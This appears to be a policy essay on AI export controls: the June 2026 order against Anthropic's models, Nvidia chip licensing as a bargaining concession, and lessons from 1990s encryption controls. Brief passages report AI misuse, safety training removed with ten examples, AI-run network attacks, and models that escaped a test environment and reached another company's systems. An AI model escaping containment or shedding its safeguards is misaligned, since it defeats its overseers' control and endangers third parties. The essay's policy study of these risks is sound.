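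The first permission, on 26 June, covered only listed American organizations, so a foreign hospital that wanted to protect its patients' records did not qualify.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but it gave these defenders only a partial substitute. Its filters block requests that could serve either attack or defense, and Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example. A programmer in Nairobi could again use Fable 5 to write software, but perhaps not to check that software for security flaws.

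### Whether attackers gain more

The case for relaxing controls depends on wider access helping defenders at least as much as attackers. This may not hold, because an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have failed to find and repair.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and its maker has a 90 percent chance of repairing each one. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw then has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that is unrepaired (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Raising the repair rate to 99 percent cuts that chance to about 5 percent. A model that helps the maker search more thoroughly can therefore be very valuable, if the maker can use it before the attacker does.

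Published repairs can also help attackers, because each one shows where a flaw was. That is how GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox in the October test that Epoch AI described. If defenders use AI to publish more repairs without getting users to install them faster, they may give attackers more flaws to exploit. But the test measured only attacks, not how many flaws Firefox's developers could have found and removed with the same model.

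Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is true, the model is useful to both attackers and defenders. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, so the model seems to be useful for attack in practice.

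This evidence supports giving defenders a head start rather than allowing unrestricted access or imposing a complete ban. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave them one, but the June order interrupted that work for two weeks, while attackers could keep using other models. Open models were only months behind in hacking, so those two weeks were a small but real part of the time defenders had to prepare.

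### Exempting named users or exempting a purpose

Officials who want to give only some people access can exempt a particular purpose, as the Wassenaar members did in 2017, or named users, as Lutnick did in June 2026.

An exemption for named users is easier to check than one based on purpose, because an attacker can always claim to be doing research. A company can confirm that a customer is on a list, and the government can remove a customer that breaks the rules. Moussouris told CyberScoop that arms control officials disapprove of exemptions based on purpose because they think people can get around them too easily.

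Nobody can list all the useful defenders in advance. Wolf reported that many of the experts who find flaws are self-taught, have no prior ties to security companies and may be unknown until they report a flaw. An exemption based on purpose lets these experts act at once, while a named list favors large organizations that officials already know. The June list also left out all foreign organizations.

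The 2017 exemption also requires the recipient to be responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the response. BIS explained in its 2022 guidance that sharing information for general research does not qualify. This requirement makes the exemption harder to abuse. The damage from a mistake is also limited, because the recipient usually learns about only one flaw or incident. Access to Mythos 5 is much broader, since someone who gets it to protect one program could use it to attack thousands of others.

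Exemption by purpose therefore suits information about particular flaws, while exemption by user suits a powerful general tool. The two can work together, though not perfectly. If an American hospital on the June list had used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a program maintained by a volunteer in Finland, it would not have needed a license to tell her how the attack worked. But she could not have used Mythos 5 to test her repair unless Anthropic got a license to give her access.

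The 2021 rule also contains a compromise between a list of named recipients and an exemption by purpose. It favors certain kinds of recipients, including banks, insurers and medical institutions, much as the encryption exemptions of 1998 did, so a foreign bank can qualify without waiting for an official to add its name. This does not help the volunteer in Finland, but it would have covered many of the foreign organizations that the June list excluded.

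Hosted models offer another possibility because their developers can monitor use after granting access, which exporters of hacking tools usually can't do. But the developers' filters face the problem Bratus and colleagues identified in 2014, that a request to find a flaw may look the same whether it comes from the program's maker or a thief. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) also warns that this approach leaves companies to judge their users' intentions, even though their commercial interests may conflict with public safety.

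A developer could make that judgment easier by asking users to prove they maintain a program, then letting the model search only that program for flaws. The volunteer in Finland might prove this by making a small change to the program's official code at the developer's request. An attacker could copy the code but would find it much harder to change the official version.

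## Relaxation as a bargaining concession

Governments sometimes relax a control as a bargaining concession. The item is as risky as before, but the government gets something in return, such as money, better trade terms or the end of a political quarrel.

A deal is not a concession in this sense if what the government receives makes misuse less likely or less harmful. In the 1990s, for example, American officials let companies export stronger encryption if they worked on key recovery, which would have helped investigators read messages. A payment from a chip company, by contrast, does not limit what a foreign army can do with the chips.

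### How to recognize a concession

Other evidence is more useful than official explanations for judging whether a government relaxed controls as a bargaining concession, because officials are expected under export control law to justify their decisions on security or foreign policy grounds.

| Evidence | Relaxation because the risk fell | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| What happened just before | A new test, a repair or a comparable foreign product | A summit, a payment or a political settlement |
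| What the government received | Conditions that make misuse harder | Benefits unrelated to misuse |
| Official records | An assessment dated before the decision | No assessment, or one written afterwards |
| What happens if those unrelated benefits stop | The control stays off | The control returns |

Motives can also be mixed. An official may decide that a chip is safe enough to sell and still charge for the license. Approving the sale is a concession only if the official would have refused without the payment, and outsiders can rarely establish that.

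### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Nvidia sold the H20, a weakened AI chip, in China because earlier controls barred it from selling its better ones there. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20 there. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), officials cited the risk of the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer and said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

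Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the control "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks with China in May and June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025), referring to an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals used in phones, vehicles and weapons. China's commerce ministry disputed this, saying in a statement reported by Pekingnology that Washington had approved the H20 on its own initiative. Lutnick and Beijing each had an interest in their own version, since a trade would mean that Washington had won a concession from China in return for the chips.

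Bessent also cited foreign availability, saying that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. Chinese companies cast doubt on this claim when they rushed to order the H20 after Nvidia announced plans to resume sales, according to Reuters' sources. The H20 also has the advantage of working with Nvidia's widely used software. It is also unclear why the government restricted the chip in April if China could match it by July.

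In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had estimated that the April restriction would cost it $15 billion in revenue, and 15 percent of that would be $2.25 billion. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said, "We negotiated a little deal" (Lichtenberg, 2025). An unnamed official quoted by The Sun also said the sales did not compromise national security. If that is true, the government had no security reason to block the sales it was charging for.

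That defense does not work for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and a federal prosecutor called such chips "integral to modern military applications".

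The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its January 2026 rule as a consequence of Trump's announcement. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS did not find that China had an equivalent chip or that the H200 had become less useful to China's military.

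Some of the rule's conditions reduce the risk. Buyers must screen their customers, and independent laboratories must check the chips' performance. Others mainly protect American customers. An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This difference is easier to explain as the result of a deal with Beijing than as a judgment about risk.

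The method of payment also changed. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made the 15 percent arrangement legally doubtful. The day after BIS announced the rule, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) set a 25 percent tariff on certain imported chips. The tariff has the same performance thresholds as the export rule (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, but as a safeguard, BIS requires the laboratory tests to take place in the United States. The chips therefore pass through American customs on their way to China, which lets the government collect its share as an import tax.

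### Where the chip policy stands

BIS has kept case-by-case review for the H200, but sales have stopped. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but he told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that by August Beijing was letting in the first deliveries under its own import licenses.

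Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government's share was about $600 million. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each. China wants to depend less on American technology, so the United States may have offered a concession that Beijing only partly wanted.

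Support in Congress for H200 sales is weak, although a House bill to ban them had not reached a committee vote by January (Roll Call, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also attacked the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

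The timing and the payments make these two reversals look like concessions, though trade peace may not have been the only motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the H200 decision for months, and Bessent warned that refusing sales would push customers towards Chinese chips. Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, have demanded the H200 license records, including the evidence behind each decision, according to Meeks's office. Those records could show whether officials assessed the risk before they approved the sales.

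### The suspended rule on affiliates

The suspension of the affiliates rule is a clearer case. The rule covers firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect, as part of the trade truce that followed Trump's meeting with Xi. In return, China suspended the broad controls on rare earths that it had announced in October.

Nothing suggests that the subsidiaries had become safer in those six weeks. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and said it had not considered the public comments on the rule. Officials could have repealed or rewritten the rule if they had concluded that it was unnecessary or badly designed. The two-month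 extension instead lets them threaten to bring it back in further talks.

The truce may have affected other controls. In February 2026, Meeks and a colleague asked Lutnick which security measures against China he had paused, who had ordered the pauses, and whether anyone had assessed the risk (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers*, 2026). As of July, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures reported by S&P Global (2026).

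### China's control on recommendation algorithms

China has bargained with export controls of its own. In August 2020 Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Two weeks later China added technology for personalized recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to transfer the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. The restriction applied to other companies too, but its timing suggests that Beijing wanted a veto over the sale.

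Beijing used that veto for five years. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business, and Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, Washington and Beijing agreed on the outline of a deal. A Chinese official said the deal included licensing the algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law.

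The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. A new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over protecting American users' data and began retraining the algorithm on that data, while ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. China allowed this one transfer, on terms that neither side has published in full, but kept recommendation technology on its export control list and can still refuse later requests.

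The algorithm was still as sensitive in September 2025 as it had been before, so the approval looks like a concession. But a license gives away less than a sale, because ByteDance still owns the original technology. Beijing may have judged that retaining ownership protected what mattered to it, in which case the terms of the transfer had reduced the risk.

### Whether the June 2026 order was political

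Some observers think politics also explains the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They could mean that officials imposed the order to punish or pressure the company, or that they withdrew it in exchange for political peace. Evidence of a political motive for imposing the order does not necessarily show that officials withdrew it as part of a bargain.

Officials had a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, as Bove recounts, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Lutnick then used a private letter to restrict only Anthropic's models. At the July hearing, Meeks complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

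The lack of an interagency review is weaker evidence of a political motive because, by Kessler's account, is-informed letters don't require one. Without a review, the State, Defense and Energy departments had no formal chance to object, and there were probably fewer records for Congress to examine.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone, Americans included, and used export law because it was available. The article says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. It also quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That would explain why the ban was so broad and so brief, even if officials held no grudge. However, Lutnick's letters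 referred to diversion, and officials did not announce that the defenses were ready when he withdrew the order.

The political explanation also has to account for the Amazon report, which Anthropic took seriously enough to build a new classifier. Kessler said the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". Those assessments would be much better evidence if officials had published one from before 12 June.

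The administration also pressed OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, to restrict the first release of GPT-5.6. This makes it less likely that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic. However, only Anthropic received a legal order, and officials may still have wanted political influence over every leading developer.

The known terms of the withdrawal do not look like concessions made to end a political dispute. Anthropic promised to let the government test its models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating bypasses, and both promises bear on misuse. None of the commitments Bove lists would give the Pentagon the uses that Anthropic had refused. But Anthropic had other reasons to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a government able to switch off its products would worry investors. Its willingness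 to make promises is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

The public evidence is not enough to establish what officials believed on 12 June, or whether they would have sent the same letter to a company they liked. A dated assessment from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would help answer the first question. To answer the second, investigators would need to know how officials had handled similar reports about other developers' models. Officials may have taken the Amazon report seriously and still acted on it more quickly because the company was Anthropic.

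### Why a concession is easier to reverse

If a government relaxes a control as a bargaining concession, restoring it can usually still keep the item from foreign users, because the item is still scarce. Restoring a control achieves little if the government relaxed it because the capability had spread, since foreign users keep the substitute.

Governments also tend to keep the legal means to restore controls after a concession. BIS can refuse the next application to sell H200s without writing a new rule, and the affiliates rule will take effect again in January unless officials stop it.

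How far a government can reverse a concession depends on the item. A developer can cut off hosted access within hours. Chips already in China will keep working for years, but their owners will eventually need replacements. A government can use model weights as a concession only once, because it can't recall them after they are exported.

A government that reverses a concession also risks losing what it received in return. If the United States restores the affiliates rule, China can restrict rare earths again. The United States had traditionally kept security controls out of trade talks, and bargaining with them may weaken allies' cooperation. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, said China had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls negotiable. He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales to China when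 Washington was willing to trade its controls away.

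## How far the encryption comparison holds for AI models

Many writers who expect governments to give up controls on AI models reason from the history of encryption. They argue that encryption controls failed because anyone could copy the software, programmers abroad could write their own, and the rules mostly burdened American companies and their customers. They conclude that because AI models are also software, controls on them will fail for the same reasons and officials will relax those controls.

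Export controls kept strong encryption out of the popular products that most people abroad used for at least some years, and officials relaxed them partly because of pressure from industry and Congress. A fair comparison with AI should therefore account for whether companies want to export a model, as well as how easily people can copy it.

### Who defends the comparison and who rejects it

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) attribute the end of the encryption controls to academic publication, open-source software and industry pressure. They see the same problem for controls on open-weight models, and add that experts who move abroad take their knowledge with them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", because governments can trace a machine much more easily than a file.

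Other defenders of the comparison focus on whom the controls restrict. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls receiving a T-shirt in Sri Lanka about 25 years ago with the source code of an encryption program printed on the back. A programmer in Germany had written the code, so American rules had not stopped it. Weeraman concludes that the rules bound only American sellers and their foreign customers, and sees the same doctrine in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The security company Corgea similarly argues that attackers would never have applied for a license. The EFF relies on its 1990s court victories, in which it argued that code is speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

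Most of these defenders concede part of the case for restrictions. Corgea accepts that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint", which makes a restriction easier to enforce than it was for encryption. The EFF acknowledges that the cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, and Weeraman admits that "not all of the worry is theatre".

Gretzinger rejects the comparison in *The Chip, Not the Code*. Encryption is mathematics, which anyone can reproduce at no cost. The methods for training AI models are also public, but using them to build a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together for months. The chips have to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. The volunteers who found a DES key in 1999 could divide the work among their personal computers, but they could not have trained a leading model that way.

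In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, former Commerce official William Reinsch lists encryption among the cases in which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look for suppliers elsewhere. But he thinks leaks did less damage when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it. With China so close in AI, he argues, a leak can make a lot of difference.

Gomes and Gretzinger disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that governments can't stop published weights from spreading. That is why Gomes wants governments to regulate chips. Researchers held much the same view before the recent disputes. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports that a researcher named Flynn recommended controls on AI chips but expected controls on general-purpose models to fail, as controls on software piracy do. Gretzinger's argument is therefore a good reason to think that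 chip controls can work, but not that controls on freely downloadable models can.

### The comparison feature by feature

The table compares the encryption software of the 1990s with open-weight models, closed weights that a thief might steal, and hosted models.

| Feature | Encryption software | Open-weight models | Stolen closed weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making an equivalent | Low | Very high | Very high | Very high |
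| Producers | Many, in many countries | A few, led by Chinese companies | A few | A few |
| Copying | Almost free | Almost free | Almost free after the theft | Users get only answers |
| Supplier's control after release | None | None | None over the stolen copy | Can change filters and close accounts |
| Measure of danger | Key length | Imperfect tests | Imperfect tests | Imperfect tests of both model and filters |
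| Effect of wider access | Mainly protects users | Helps defenders and attackers | Helps the thief | Depends on filters and customers |

### Making an equivalent

In the 1990s one programmer could write a strong encryption program, as Zimmermann did with PGP. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the leading edge of AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by between 32 and 525 over five years. They also estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power for leading models is in the United States and China.

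High costs keep most countries from producing capable models, but a single capable producer beyond American control can supply everyone by publishing its weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as Chinese competitors to the closed American models. Chip controls have not stopped such companies. Gomes points out that DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe hardware restrictions, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that changes in algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

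The small number of AI producers gives governments an option they lacked with encryption. Hundreds of encryption products came from many countries, some of which had never restricted exports, so no single foreign government could have cut off the supply. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their model weights. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control, and President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech.

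Foreign AI models also replace American ones less fully than foreign encryption did. A well-designed German program with a 128-bit key protected messages as well as an American one. An open model months behind the best closed one can't do all the same work.

### Copying and recall

Open-weight models are the most like encryption software, because their developers can't recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Matt Blaze found a similar weakness in the Clipper chip, which let users keep the strong encryption and leave out the part that gave the government access. But the researchers ran their attack on the AI model through OpenAI's paid service, so closed models are also vulnerable if their developers let customers retrain them.

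Even open models differ from encryption, because the largest need expensive machines to run, while a 1990s encryption program ran on an ordinary personal computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people would have to rent that much hardware, and a government can regulate the companies that rent it out. This difference may shrink, since smaller models already run on consumer machines, and Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

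The United States has never controlled published open weights, so it has no controls on them to relax. For these models, the history of encryption is mainly a warning against introducing controls.

Closed weights resemble encryption software only after someone steals them. Even then, an intelligence service that stole them would have good reason to keep them to itself, whereas PGP's users shared the software.

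Developers of closed models also have much less commercial reason to lobby than encryption companies did. Encryption companies wanted to sell their programs around the world and lobbied for years for permission, while developers of closed models want to keep the weights private even where they could legally export them. This may help explain why the 2025 entry for weights stayed on the control list for eighteen months after officials decided not to enforce it.

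Hosted models are the least like encryption software. According to Tech Policy Press, export rules assume a distinct transfer of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service that people can use continuously. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, Anthropic's new classifier applied to every user at once. By contrast, companies had left export-grade encryption in so many programs that attackers could still exploit it in 2015.

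The developer of a hosted model can also notice misuse, whereas Zimmermann had no way to see what people did with PGP. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations, though the group had already broken into a few of them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that debates about chips and weights have obscured the question of how to control a model's answers.

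Satellite navigation may be a better precedent for hosted models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Fear of losing access was probably not the only reason, since Europe and China also wanted the jobs. Still, the case suggests that relaxing a control does not restore trust if the supplier can still switch off the service.

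### What the comparison predicts

The June order was easier to enforce than the encryption controls but did not last as long. It ended after 18 days, while general limits on key length lasted for most of the 1990s.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains the reversal as encryption's defenders would, arguing that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But other models had matched Fable 5 only on the tasks in Amazon's report. The disruption to American users explains the reversal at least as well. The encryption rules left Americans free to use any encryption they liked, whereas the June order led Anthropic to cut off its American customers too.

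Officials may also want to keep the power to control models even if foreigners can find substitutes. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The Clinton administration likewise used export permission to push companies towards key recovery, but companies and customers refused. An AI developer is in a weaker position to refuse when the government can shut down its hosted models in an afternoon.

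### Measuring the danger

Officials could read an encryption product's key length from its specifications, which let them relax the controls in published steps. Key length was an imperfect measure of strength, since a badly designed product can be weak despite a long key, but exporters could tell whether their products exceeded the limit.

AI models have no equally good measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2025. Gomes objects that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, so these thresholds miss some of the most dangerous changes.

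Governments can test a model's abilities directly, but the answer depends on the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
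| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the strongest models |
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average, for the most capable models |

Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far through the network as the closed models, but it completed the attack only about a sixth as often and failed entirely at the hardest browser task. An official could use the first result to argue that controlling the closed models was pointless, or the last to argue that the control was still worth keeping. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than these figures suggest.

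Gradual relaxation is harder for AI models because there is no simple measure of hacking ability. Officials once allowed exports of encryption with keys up to 56 bits, but they can't set a similar limit on hacking ability. In June 2026, Lutnick instead eased the order by naming approved users.

### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A criminal can use it to hide a plan, but not to carry out the crime itself. An AI model can do much of the work of an attack, as one did in the campaign that Anthropic detected. AI models can also prevent attacks. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers had known about, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

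The benefits of encryption also reached people who knew nothing about it. A small clinic got secure connections when a software company updated its browser. AI tools for defense are harder to use safely, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-funded organizations to gain while poorer ones with old systems fall further behind. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping open models available so that defensive tools can spread. That would make the tools cheaper for the clinic, but someone there would still have to run them and install the patches. Basic precautions still work for now, because the known AI-run campaigns have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems.

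The encryption comparison holds less well for biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. The same knowledge can help laboratories develop treatments, but protecting people from a new disease takes longer than sending a software repair to millions of computers, which a company can do overnight.

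### Whether free encryption did the harm officials predicted

In 1999, John Hamre warned that H.R. 850, a bill to free most encryption exports, would have severe consequences for national security. His warning was never fully tested, because the bill never became law and the government never relaxed the controls as far as he feared.

American intelligence agencies could still monitor communications after the relaxation. In 2013, more than a decade later, Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed what Kehl and colleagues call the NSA's "pervasive surveillance programs". The agency had also tried to weaken internet security to make its spying easier, so part of its success came from making other people less secure. The disclosures are strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but they do not show how much the agency missed because of encryption.

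The evidence from law enforcement is more ambiguous. In September 2014 Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default. FBI Director James Comey said this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law" and could seriously hinder investigations. His complaint came fifteen years after the White House announced the relaxation and concerned a default setting, not exports. Either the warnings of the 1990s were exaggerated, or the harm came late because people were slow to adopt strong encryption.

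Both sides had an interest in the answer. Comey wanted Congress to guarantee investigators access, while Kehl and colleagues opposed such access and argued that online banking, electronic medical records and other services had proved encryption's supporters right. Those benefits are real, but they don't show how many investigations failed. A count of the cases in which encryption stopped the police, with their outcomes, would be better evidence than Comey's warning or the growth of online banking.

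The encryption experience is a good reason to ask officials for evidence when they predict disaster from AI exports, but not to assume that they are wrong, because the harms are different. Encryption deprived governments of information, some of which they could get in other ways, for instance from a suspect's device or from a company that stored the messages. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack has no alternative source for them unless it prepared one beforehand.

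Some harm from AI has also already happened, though export controls would not have prevented all of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running the models itself, so no foreign customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the incident on poor containment and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards.

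AI capabilities are also spreading faster than encryption did. About fifteen years passed between the decision to lift controls on most encryption exports and the point when the main smartphones encrypted data by default, which gave investigators and intelligence agencies time to find other methods. Open models now match older closed ones within months, so hospitals and software companies have much less time to prepare.

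## Which safeguards outlast a relaxation

Governments usually keep part of a control when they loosen it, and that part may be the only protection left while a capability spreads. Which safeguards remain depends largely on how the control is loosened. If officials create a license exception but leave the item on the control list, they can attach conditions, such as a review before export or a report afterwards. Taking the item off the list removes those conditions along with the license requirement.

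The 2025 license exception for model weights came with security conditions, which ended when BIS deleted the list entry in November 2026. Export law no longer sets security requirements for a developer's best model.

### What the encryption rules kept in 2000

Encryption products stayed on the control list after January 2000, so the Commerce Department could keep its technical reviews, sales reports, embargoes and licenses for some government buyers. High-end routers, for example, did not count as retail products, so selling them to a foreign government still required a license. The department also continued to decide case by case on toolkits, which programmers use to build encryption into other software.

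In October 2000 the department dropped most of these requirements for exports to 23 favored countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, exporters to those countries still needed a license for "cryptanalytic items" (code-breaking tools). Ordinary businesses rarely used such tools, so few companies had a commercial reason to object.

The table compares the Bureau of Export Administration's licensing work in fiscal year 2000, which ended on 30 September, with its work in fiscal year 1999. The 1999 figures come from the Bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

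| Encryption license applications | Fiscal year 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | 1,749 | 1,094 |
| Approved | 1,517 ($3.7 billion) | 842 ($1.9 billion) |
| Denied | 20 ($13 million) | 9 ($3 million) |
| Returned without a decision | 212 ($202 million) | 243 ($160 million) |

The Bureau attributed the 37 percent fall in applications largely to the wider license exception. Officials denied less than 1 percent of applications in 2000, but the license requirement may also have deterred companies from attempting sales they expected officials to refuse.

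The number of product reviews did not fall. Between 14 January and the end of September 2000, the Bureau handled 680 requests to review products with keys longer than 64 bits. They covered 1,077 items, 65 percent of which qualified as retail. In all of the previous fiscal year it had handled 660 roughly similar cases, 309 of them approvals under a license exception and 351 requests to class products as mass-market. Officials learn who is buying from license applications and how a product works from reviews, so after the relaxation they learned less about individual buyers but probably at least as much about products.

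Sales reports restored some of the information officials had lost about buyers, but the department began cutting the reporting requirements within months. The October rules ended reporting on retail operating systems, desktop programs such as browsers and email software, and exports by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The Bureau also acknowledged that it could not detect every export. Commercial sales usually left a trail for investigators, but people could also send software over the internet, and controls were harder to enforce on open-source programs than on proprietary ones. The company BMC Engineering told the Bureau that online sellers had no way to verify who their customers were. The embargo could do little to stop an Iranian student from downloading a program under a false name, though it could stop an American company from signing a contract with an Iranian bank.

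### How the encryption duties shrank

In June 2010 BIS let companies classify most ordinary encryption products themselves and export them without waiting for a technical review, if they registered with BIS and sent it a list each year. BIS dropped the registration in 2016. In March 2021 it ended the yearly list for most mass-market products. It also stopped requiring people who publish encryption source code to notify it by email, unless the code used unpublished methods that no standards body had adopted.

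The remaining rules apply mainly to products that could strengthen a foreign government's networks or help it break into other people's. BIS still reviews such products before export, including high-capacity network equipment, non-public source code and code-breaking tools. Exporters report many of these sales twice a year and need a license to sell the products to governments outside a group of favored countries. Embargoes still cover countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

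BIS enforced the license requirement for government buyers against Wind River Systems, a software company owned by Intel. Between 2008 and 2011, Wind River exported about $2.9 million of operating software containing encryption to government buyers and others in China, Russia, Israel and elsewhere without the required licenses. In October 2014 it agreed to pay a $750,000 penalty, about a quarter of the sales' value. Wind River reported the exports itself, so the case is stronger evidence that companies took the rule seriously than that BIS could detect violations.

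### Why key recovery failed as a safeguard

For several years the government treated key recovery as the main safeguard that would make strong encryption safe to export, but the reviews and reports outlasted it. The Clinton administration was already removing its conditions in December 1998, when, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, a new rule ended reviews of the foreign companies that would hold the keys and stopped requiring exporters to submit business plans. By January 2000 exporters did not have to offer key recovery at all.

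Key recovery changed the product itself, while a technical review required only time and paperwork from the exporter. Exporters therefore had a much stronger commercial reason to fight key recovery than reviews. Key recovery also depended on other governments, whereas the Commerce Department could run its reviews alone.

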